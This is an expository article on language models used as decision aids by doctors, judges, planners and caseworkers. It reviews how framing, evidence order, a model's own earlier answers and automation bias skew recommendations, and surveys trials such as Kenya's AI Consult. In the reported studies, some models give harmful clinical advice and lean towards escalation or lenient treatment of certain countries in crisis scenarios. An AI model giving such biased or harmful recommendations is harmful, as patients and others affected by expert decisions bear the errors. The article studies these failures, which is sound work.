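# Language models as decision aids in high-stakes settings: how a model's own framing and earlier answers bias its recommendations

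## What a decision aid does and how its own text can affect it

A decision aid gives information or recommendations to a human expert, who makes the decision. Examples include checklists, risk calculators and drug-interaction alerts. Large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, are a more recent addition. Doctors, judges, military planners and officials now describe a case to a model in ordinary prose and ask it to list the options, weigh them and recommend one. If the expert asks a further question, the model uses its earlier reply as part of the input for its next answer, and the expert has by then read that reply too. A first recommendation can therefore influence later ones more than the facts of the case justify.

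### Decision aids and automated decisions

Whether a system is an aid depends largely on what its user does. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes software that supports a clinician's judgement from software meant to "replace or direct" it. Even a ranked list of possible diagnoses counts as support. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

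In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, defines a decision about a person as "solely automated" if no human has a meaningful part in it. To have a meaningful part, someone with the training to understand the system's limits must look at the relevant data before the decision takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. They must do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough.

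A system may be more than a decision aid even if a person signs off on the result. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), considered a credit score that the German agency SCHUFA computed and passed to banks. The banks made the lending decisions, but a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court held that where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision. The same output can therefore be an aid in one office and in effect a decision in another. An aid can also become a decision without any change to the software, if the people reading its output stop questioning it.

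### An illustrative case

In an invented case, an emergency physician describes to a language model a 67-year-old woman who has been breathless for two days. She has a cough, a temperature of 38.1 °C and a shadow at the base of the right lung on her chest X-ray. She has also spent most of the past week in bed with a bad back. The model ranks pneumonia first, ahead of heart failure and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs). An hour later, the laboratory reports a high level of D-dimer, a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. The physician returns to the same conversation and asks whether the plan should change.

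Real doctors can mistake a clot in the lung for pneumonia. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) warns that the symptoms of a clot resemble those of other conditions, and lists long bed rest as a risk factor. Kenig, Sigawi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of pulmonary embolism events in patients with suspected pneumonia*, point out that lung tissue damaged by a clot can look like an infection on an X-ray. Deng, Lai and He (2024), in *Pulmonary thromboembolism*, describe a 63-year-old woman whose doctors diagnosed pneumonia and only later found a clot. One reason they suggest is that nobody investigated her abnormal D-dimer result far enough.

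The work in the invented case falls into six steps, and each of them produces text:

1. Describing the case. The physician's message, and any summary the model makes of it, determine which facts are available and which come first.
2. Listing options. Here, the three diagnoses.
3. Evaluating them. The model sets the cough, the temperature and the X-ray against each diagnosis.
4. Recommending. It puts pneumonia first and suggests antibiotics.
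5. Explaining. It gives reasons, which the physician may copy into the notes.
6. Revising. The D-dimer result arrives and the earlier steps may need doing again.

A person can take over any of these steps and leave the others to the model. Mistakes tend to carry forward. A diagnosis that is missing from the list cannot be chosen in the comparison, and if the description leaves out the week in bed, later steps cannot take it into account. Revision should therefore cover every earlier step, including the list. A question like "does this change the plan?" encourages the model to reconsider only the recommendation.

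### How an answer becomes input

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each new token x_t comes from a distribution P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), where x_1, …, x_(t−1) are the tokens already in the text. According to *Chat templates*, documentation from the open-model distributor Hugging Face, all language models continue a sequence of tokens in this way, whether or not they were trained to chat.

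A model's context is the text in front of it, including the response it is writing. *Context windows*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory", as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. If a response opens with "most likely pneumonia", the explanation that follows continues from those words, and a different opening would have made a different explanation probable. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the answer then depends on that reasoning in the same way.

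Hugging Face explains that a model receives a chat as one sequence, usually with special tokens that mark where each user or model turn begins. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, the developer's program by default resends the full conversation with every new request. The physician's second question therefore reaches the model along with the case, the three diagnoses, the preference for pneumonia and the reasons for it.

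According to the same guide, a developer can write the earlier model turns, so they need not come from the model. A passage's place in a model turn identifies it as the model's own earlier answer. A researcher can therefore show a model the same recommendation once as its own work and once as somebody else's.

In long conversations, the earlier text may not remain intact. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes compaction, in which an application nearing the context limit has the model summarise the conversation and then replaces the original with the summary. For the invented patient, a summary might keep "probable pneumonia, antibiotics started" but omit the week in bed, leaving the model with the diagnosis but without some of the evidence against it.

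The alternative is a fresh context, a new session that contains the case but none of the model's earlier answers. The comparison is between two distributions:

P(second answer | case, first answer, D-dimer result)

P(second answer | case, D-dimer result)

Any difference between them is the effect of having the first answer in the context. Whether that effect is a bias is a separate, harder question.

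### Three routes of influence

Wording and the option set can affect a decision before the model recommends anything. Framing is how someone words and arranges the same facts about a case, its options or its risks. If the physician opens with the cough and the temperature and mentions the week in bed last, the message reads like a description of a chest infection. The same facts in the reverse order read more like a clot. The model adds its own framing when it restates the case, or when it describes a CT scan as "further exposure to radiation" instead of "a quick way to rule out a clot". The option set is the list of diagnoses or actions put forward for comparison, and its effect is more direct. If the third entry had been asthma, nothing in the list would have prompted a physician to consider a clot.

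The model's earlier answer can affect how it answers the second question. When the context already contains "pneumonia" and a paragraph of supporting reasons, the model may rate pneumonia higher because it has already chosen it (choice-supportive bias), or judge the plan more favourably because the conversation presents the plan as its own (self-attribution bias). Both can happen even if the physician asks a neutral question, such as "here is the D-dimer, please reassess", because the first answer is still in the context.

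The remaining way a model's text can affect a decision is through the expert who reads it. By the time the D-dimer comes back, the physician has known for an hour that the model ranked pneumonia first. They may have started antibiotics and stopped asking about swelling in the patient's legs. Automation bias is accepting a system's advice without enough checking, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The FDA calls these errors of commission and omission, and adds that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has too little time to consider anything else. The physician would make an error of commission by treating the patient for pneumonia alone because the model recommended it, and an error of omission by not ordering a scan because the model didn't mention one.

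Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe the outcome, whatever its cause. If a physician who is tired of false alarms ignores a model's suggestion to scan a patient who has a clot, the patient is no better off than if the physician had trusted a bad answer. Teaching people to distrust a decision aid can therefore replace overreliance with underreliance.

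The routes also affect one another. Suppose the physician's second message is "My pneumonia patient has a high D-dimer, still happy with the plan?" The physician is now presenting the diagnosis the model ranked first as a fact about the case. Starting a fresh context would not help much if the physician pasted in that sentence, because it contains the model's earlier answer.

### When consistency is warranted

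Suppose the model replies to the second question that pneumonia is still the most likely diagnosis. That answer could reflect bias, or it could be correct. We can use made-up numbers to illustrate how to tell. Before the D-dimer result, assume the chances are 60% pneumonia, 20% heart failure and 20% clot. Assume also that 90% of patients with a clot have a high D-dimer, as do 40% of patients with either of the other conditions. Half of the patients will then have a high result (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, a patient with a high result has a 0.18 / 0.5, or 36%, chance of a clot. The chance of pneumonia falls to 48% and that of heart failure to 16%.

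So pneumonia is still the most likely diagnosis. But the chance of a clot has nearly doubled, and the American College of Cardiology recommends imaging when D-dimer is elevated, normally with a CT scan of the lung arteries. A reply that still ranks pneumonia first but recommends the scan is correct and consistent with the first answer. It would be a mistake to keep that ranking without recommending the scan, or to diagnose a clot from the D-dimer alone.

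How much a model should revise its estimate after a D-dimer result depends on the patients, so anyone judging a revision too small or too large first needs to know how informative the test is in that group. Kenig and colleagues studied 846 people with suspected pneumonia whom doctors at a Jerusalem hospital had sent for a CT scan, of whom 106 (12.5%) had a clot. D-dimer exceeded the usual cut-off in about 97% of the tested patients with a clot and about 98% of those without one, since infection also raises it. A result above the cut-off therefore barely changes the probability of a clot in that group. But doctors had already selected these patients for scanning, in many cases presumably because of their D-dimer, so the figures probably understate how informative the test is for unselected patients.

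The earlier answer may deserve some weight as well. If the model wrote it from the same description, it contains no new facts about the patient, and a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. Actual models do not repeat every inference each time, so the first answer can still supply a calculated dose, an observation about the X-ray that a second pass would miss, or something the model looked up. But it is not independent evidence, and a model that treats "pneumonia" in its own first answer as a further sign of pneumonia counts the cough and fever twice.

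Anchoring is the usual term for the influence of a first value or suggestion on a later judgement, but that influence is not always an error. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the classic paper on the subject, treats adjustment from a starting value as one of several mental shortcuts that are usually effective but lead to systematic errors. Chapman and Johnson's *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (1999) refers to "random and uninformative starting points", and any influence from a starting point like that is an error. In medicine, the term covers holding on to an initial diagnosis despite later evidence against it, as in Ly, Shekelle and Song's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023). A competent first diagnosis is informative, so it should have some influence on later judgement, and only influence beyond that is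 bias.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) observe in *Martingale Score* that the excess is difficult to detect in a single case, because a justified update that agrees with the earlier view looks much like a biased one. They propose looking across many cases for a pattern that good reasoning would not produce. If a reasoner gives a clot a probability p before seeing the evidence, the probabilities it gives afterwards should also average p. The made-up numbers follow this rule. A high D-dimer raises the probability of a clot from 20% to 36%, and a low one reduces it to 4%. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 20%. He and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. Under the rule, its slope should be zero. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, meaning that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. *LLM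 sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the same slope to look for both entrenchment and the opposite fault, over-reaction to new data, which a negative slope indicates.

The slope alone can't distinguish a perfect reasoner from a model that ignores every test result. Such a model would never change its numbers, so its slope would also be exactly zero.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct, has a similar weakness. He and colleagues note that language models are often poorly calibrated, but even good calibration can hide a failure to revise an estimate after new evidence. If 20% of patients like the invented one have a clot, a model that puts the chance at 20% both before and after the D-dimer result is calibrated both times. The error shows up only when someone looks separately at the patients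 with a high D-dimer, 36% of whom have a clot in the made-up numbers.

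## How experts use language models, and what trials have found

Much of the work doctors give to language models comes before any recommendation. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the patient records of a European university hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months. In the one-month pilot, summaries, information retrieval and draft notes made up more than 70% of interactions. A summary can still affect the decision, because a doctor who reads it instead of the full file sees only what the model included.

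Other systems comment directly on a diagnosis or treatment. The most thoroughly studied is AI Consult, a tool used in Kenyan primary care. Researchers have evaluated it by the quality of clinicians' notes and by patient outcomes.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how Penda developed the tool. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit:

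1. The clinician fills in the electronic record. Leaving any of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medication) triggers the tool.
2. The software sends the model the record as it stands at that moment, without the patient's name or other identifiers. Standing instructions go with it, including a summary of Kenyan guidelines, some facts about Penda's clinics and examples of minor and serious problems.
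3. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. This takes less than three seconds on average.
4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the record or leaves it alone. A change triggers another check.

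In one published example, a clinician diagnosed a vomiting two-year-old with tonsillitis but did not include the anaemia shown by the child's blood test. The tool raised a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. In another example, an alert led a clinician to cancel an antibiotic for a toddler with simple diarrhoea.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first ran them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking each field as the clinician leaves it lets the clinician make corrections before explaining the plan.

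This design also affects how the clinician and the model influence each other. The clinician enters a diagnosis before the model comments on it, so the first diagnosis is largely the clinician's own, although alerts on earlier fields may have affected it. The model always evaluates a case that someone has already framed. Korom and colleagues describe each check as using the record rather than a running conversation. If so, an earlier reply can influence a later one only through what the clinician typed or copied into the record. That should limit self-attribution bias, but it may also make the advice less stable. One clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

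### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues then had 108 physicians use the written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

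In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Errors were common, so these relative reductions are large in absolute terms, with about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

The study's headline figure of 39,849 visits appears to be a mistake. The paper's tables list 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, a total of 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first number as 20,859, with two digits swapped. The error rates come from the rated sample, so the mistake hardly affects them.

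Two other limitations of the study matter more. The raters saw only the clinical records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did. Also, when two raters scored the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was what statisticians class as "fair", which is well above chance but far from reliable.

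Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. Their ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 22% and 19%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. One explanation the researchers offer is that clinicians had been writing for a language model, so their records scored better with other language models. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, could also raise scores where GPT-4o's suggestions ended up in the record. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of the researchers, though the physicians' ratings do not depend on its models' ratings.

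The benefit depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. In the first month the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

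Such coaching could also give clinicians a reason to follow the tool when it is wrong, if their managers count unresolved alerts. The rate of unresolved alerts would fall in that case too, so a lower rate does not by itself show that clinicians are relying on the tool appropriately.

The extra checking also lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

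### The 2026 trial: did patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested how the same tool affected patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care elsewhere, missed diagnoses, inappropriate prescriptions and deaths. Physicians who did not know which group a patient belonged to decided whether each event counted.

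Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI Consult group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of failure are the chance that treatment fails divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio below 1 means the odds were lower in the AI group.

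The adjusted ratio comes from a statistical model that allows each clinic and each clinical officer a different underlying failure rate. In effect, it compares patients with others at the same clinic. The raw percentages don't account for differences between clinics, and the balance between the two groups varied widely from clinic to clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group was larger, because their patients are sicker or more likely to return, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

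A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the tool lowers the treatment failure rate from 5% to 4% at clinic A and from 2% to 1% at clinic B. If 800 of the AI group's 1,000 patients are at clinic A and 800 of the control group's 1,000 are at clinic B, the AI group has 34 failures (32 at clinic A and 2 at clinic B) and the control group has 26 (10 at clinic A and 16 at clinic B). The tool looks harmful even though it helps at both clinics. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their own data. Clinic mix is a likely cause, but confirming it would require the failure rate at each clinic.

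Even after adjustment, the trial did not establish a benefit. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the data are compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably.

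The trial was also too small to measure rare harms well. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients.

The written record did improve. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that the panel approved of the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (1.25 to 2.34). The result for diagnosis was similar. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, although the tool did not change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever.

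Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's statement that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. This could explain why better plans did not lead to visibly better outcomes, since even a real improvement in reasoning would change few of them. The plans may also have been less good for the patients than they looked.

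### When someone else examines the same patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that second possibility with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, received a language model's feedback and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan. The physician later assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection.

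The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians who had examined those patients saw little improvement. The share of plans with a missing diagnosis stayed at 43%. The share with a missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, while the number of tests the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

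Academic doctors who reviewed the notes for 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues noticed that much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have had a better idea of which patients would benefit from more aggressive treatment. Either way, an evaluation based on notes can give a much more favourable result than one based on examining the patient.

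The study also found that health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, which averaged 3.75 per patient. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, which limits how well their review can protect against bad advice.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The clinicians who used AI Consult had more training than the Nigerian health workers, and the advice in its red alerts was mostly good. In the 2026 trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with a red alert. The panel judged 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% mostly so. It judged 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest.

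Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel also judged whether each decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified, and concluded that 71.6% were not. The counts in the trial's flow diagram show where those decisions fell:

| What the clinician did | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
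| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it in part | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, clinicians followed the advice only in part or not at all. In most of these cases, they acted on part of an alert and left the rest. This is strong evidence of underreliance, so a warning to "trust AI less" would be the wrong lesson for these clinicians.

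The panel's verdict is limited, though, because its members had not met the patients, and the Nigerian study shows how much that can matter. Some clinicians may have had good reasons they did not write down. In the survey for the 2025 study, one clinician wrote that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Others wanted the tool to consider which drugs were available locally.

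The sample also offered few chances to observe overreliance. Only 42 of the 1,000 outputs were unsafe or inappropriate, so even a clinician who accepted every output would have been right most of the time. A review of red alerts cannot detect errors of omission because it excludes visits without an alert.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the 2024 version of the tool and found that clinicians often ignored sound advice but also let harmful advice into the final record. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the Kenyan clinics. The advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers also identified harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. Penda's own audit of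 100 outputs from that version had found none that were unsafe, which suggests that the audit was too small or its reviewers too lenient.

### A copilot that listens to the consultation

AI Consult comments on what a clinician has written. Another design suggests diagnoses during the consultation. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a tool that transcribes the conversation and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggested questions and examinations. The doctor can use or ignore any of it and submits the final diagnoses.

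Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, using cases from a set of 40 deliberately difficult ones. The trial randomized whether the doctor could see the copilot in each consultation. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

Doctors' lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 62.3% of consultations without the copilot and 74.6% with it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The difference of 12.3 percentage points has a wide confidence interval, from 2.7 to 22.6. The doctor's first choice was correct in 47.8% of consultations without the copilot and 57% with it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the copilot.

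Cusacovich and colleagues also looked for overreliance by running the copilot in every consultation, even when the doctor couldn't see it. When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). Doctors who couldn't see it still did so in 19 of 47 (40%), presumably because the same features of the case misled both them and the model. Counting all 29 matches as overreliance would therefore greatly exaggerate it. After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion increased matching diagnoses by an estimated 17 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 37, which is compatible with both serious overreliance and none. Larger experiments that deliberately show experts wrong advice give clearer answers.

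The copilot's benefit was greatest in the hardest cases, while in the easiest quarter doctors did about 8 points worse with it. This pattern is less informative than it looks, because the researchers defined a case as hard if unassisted doctors had done badly on it. Some cases would have counted as hard only because those doctors happened to do badly, and the copilot group would appear to improve on them even if the tool had no effect.

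The doctors could not consult guidelines, websites or colleagues in either condition, so the trial compares using the copilot with working from memory. An ordinary reference source might have provided part of the same benefit. Doctors with the copilot also did not do detectably better than the copilot alone. The affiliations listed on the paper include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

### Courts and legal work

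Outside medicine, the evidence is thinner, and less of it concerns real decisions. One documented use by a judge is in *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a decision of the UK's First-tier Tribunal on the disclosure of documents in a tax dispute. The judge, Christopher McNall, stated in the decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them, did no legal research with the tool and took responsibility for the outcome. The case suited this approach because there was no hearing and nobody's honesty was in question. One judge's account does not show how often such summaries omit something important.

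*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on legal work, though with law students and invented assignments. The students completed six tasks with a general reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview), with a legal tool that retrieves sources (Vincent AI), or with no AI. They could edit or discard whatever the models wrote. Both tools made them more productive on most tasks. The reasoning model also deepened their analysis, but it introduced some fabricated material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many fabrications as work done without AI.

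### Military planning and intelligence

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI that uses language models and simulations to help military staff draft plans, allocate resources and test options in wargames. The system was to be deployed first at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Military planners and commanders still make the decisions. The announcement contains no measurements of whether the system improves plans.

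Public measurements of models' advice in this field come from simulations. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios and asked them to choose between responses to international crises. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. These models are now old. No official received their advice, so the experiment measured the models' leanings but not their effect on a commander. Intelligence agencies publish even less about how analysts use language models.

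### Public administration

Britain's Home Office has tested language models on asylum claims, where an error can send someone back to persecution. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools. One summarises an applicant's interview transcript, and the other finds and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's country. Neither recommends an outcome, and a caseworker decides the claim.

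The Home Office estimated that the first tool saved 23 minutes per case and the second 37 minutes. But it withdrew 9% of the interview summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. References let a caseworker check a statement against the applicant's own words, but they are less useful for finding something the summary left out. For that, the caseworker would have to read the transcript, which would use up some of the time saved.

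## How wording and the list of options change a recommendation

### Gain and loss wording

"Of 100 patients who have this operation, 90 survive" and "of 100 patients who have this operation, 10 die" state the same fact. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that people often choose differently depending on which version they read, and language models' recommendations often change too. In the invented case, the chance of a clot after the high D-dimer result is 36%. The model's advice about a scan should be the same whether the physician says there is a 36% chance the patient has a clot or a 64% chance she doesn't.

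Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on pairs of this kind. Their benchmark, FRAMEBENCH-HPS, contains 240 invented scenarios, 60 each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In each, someone is considering a step such as starting a treatment, investing savings in a friend's company or signing a settlement. The researchers set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and stated each chance in three ways, which produced 2,880 prompts. In one example, the gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome", the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't, and the neutral version gives an "estimated probability of a positive outcome". The models saw each prompt separately and had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

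The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups, or 32.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 34.4%). A group is one model's answers to all three versions of a scenario at one probability. When the recommendation differed, it was usually one step more cautious in the loss version, changing from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups (0.6%). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its answer in 63% of groups, and the other six models did so in 22% to 33%.

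The models also rated the step as riskier in the loss version, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The difference was largest when a good outcome was unlikely (0.54 points at a 20% chance) and smallest when it was likely (0.11 points at 80%). Three people rated a sample of the replies without knowing which version each one answered, and they also found that replies to the loss versions presented more risk.

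Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes could have been due to chance. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran every prompt three times on three of the models. Answers to the same version disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%. Chance therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect.

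Two remedies tested on the same scenarios reduced the share of changed recommendations, which was originally 34.2%. Probability canonicalisation, which replaces the original sentence with one that gives both numbers (here a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of none), reduced it to 6.7%. Keeping the original wording but instructing the model to work out both probabilities and disregard the phrasing reduced it only to 22.8%.

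Canonicalisation works by making the gain and loss prompts identical, so the remaining 6.7% is about what repeated runs of the same prompt would produce. The model stays as sensitive to wording as before. The method is still useful, because software or a careful physician can state both numbers every time. But it only works where there are numbers to convert, and most of what a physician writes about a patient has none.

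The scenarios also have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show which wording produced better advice. Many are only two sentences long and omit what failure would involve and what the alternatives are. "Uncertain" is a defensible reply to most of them, and a small change in wording may be enough to turn it into "no". The effect could be weaker when a model has a full patient record to reason from.

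### The order of evidence

Under Bayes' theorem, two pieces of evidence lead to the same final probability whichever comes first. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds when models judge guilt. They used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence, and reversed the order in half of the trials. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each gave 720 final ratings from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, the model also had to rate guilt after the first passage.

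The comparison data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, rated the same cases. These are the average final ratings:

| | Ratings per case | Evidence of innocence last | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
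| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all gave higher ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o or in people. The table gives raw averages, and the mix of cases varied a little between conditions, so GPT-5.2's small differences are approximate. But its order effect remained clear after Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case.

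In people, the extra rating increased the influence of whichever passage came last. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the evidence of innocence came last and by 1.27 when the evidence of guilt did. GPT-5.2's final rating rose mainly when the evidence of guilt came last. These increases may occur because the model's first number, which is still in the context, biases the second towards it. But Bessis and colleagues did not include a neutral question at the halfway point, so they cannot rule out that the effect comes simply from answering twice.

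The researchers tried telling the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be prepared to justify the rating, but no instruction removed the order effect in either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, and the other two made no reliable difference. In GPT-5.2, the instruction about justification roughly doubled the order effect, adding 0.39 points. The models had to reply with only a number, and the study did not test prompts that ask for written reasoning first.

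These results also cast doubt on the idea that the physician's message plays down the week in bed by mentioning it last. If a model gives extra weight to what it reads last, as these two did, that order would emphasise the week in bed instead. It would be unwise to rely on either effect, since six criminal cases are weak evidence of how a model reads a clinical history.

### The user's diagnosis and the user's question

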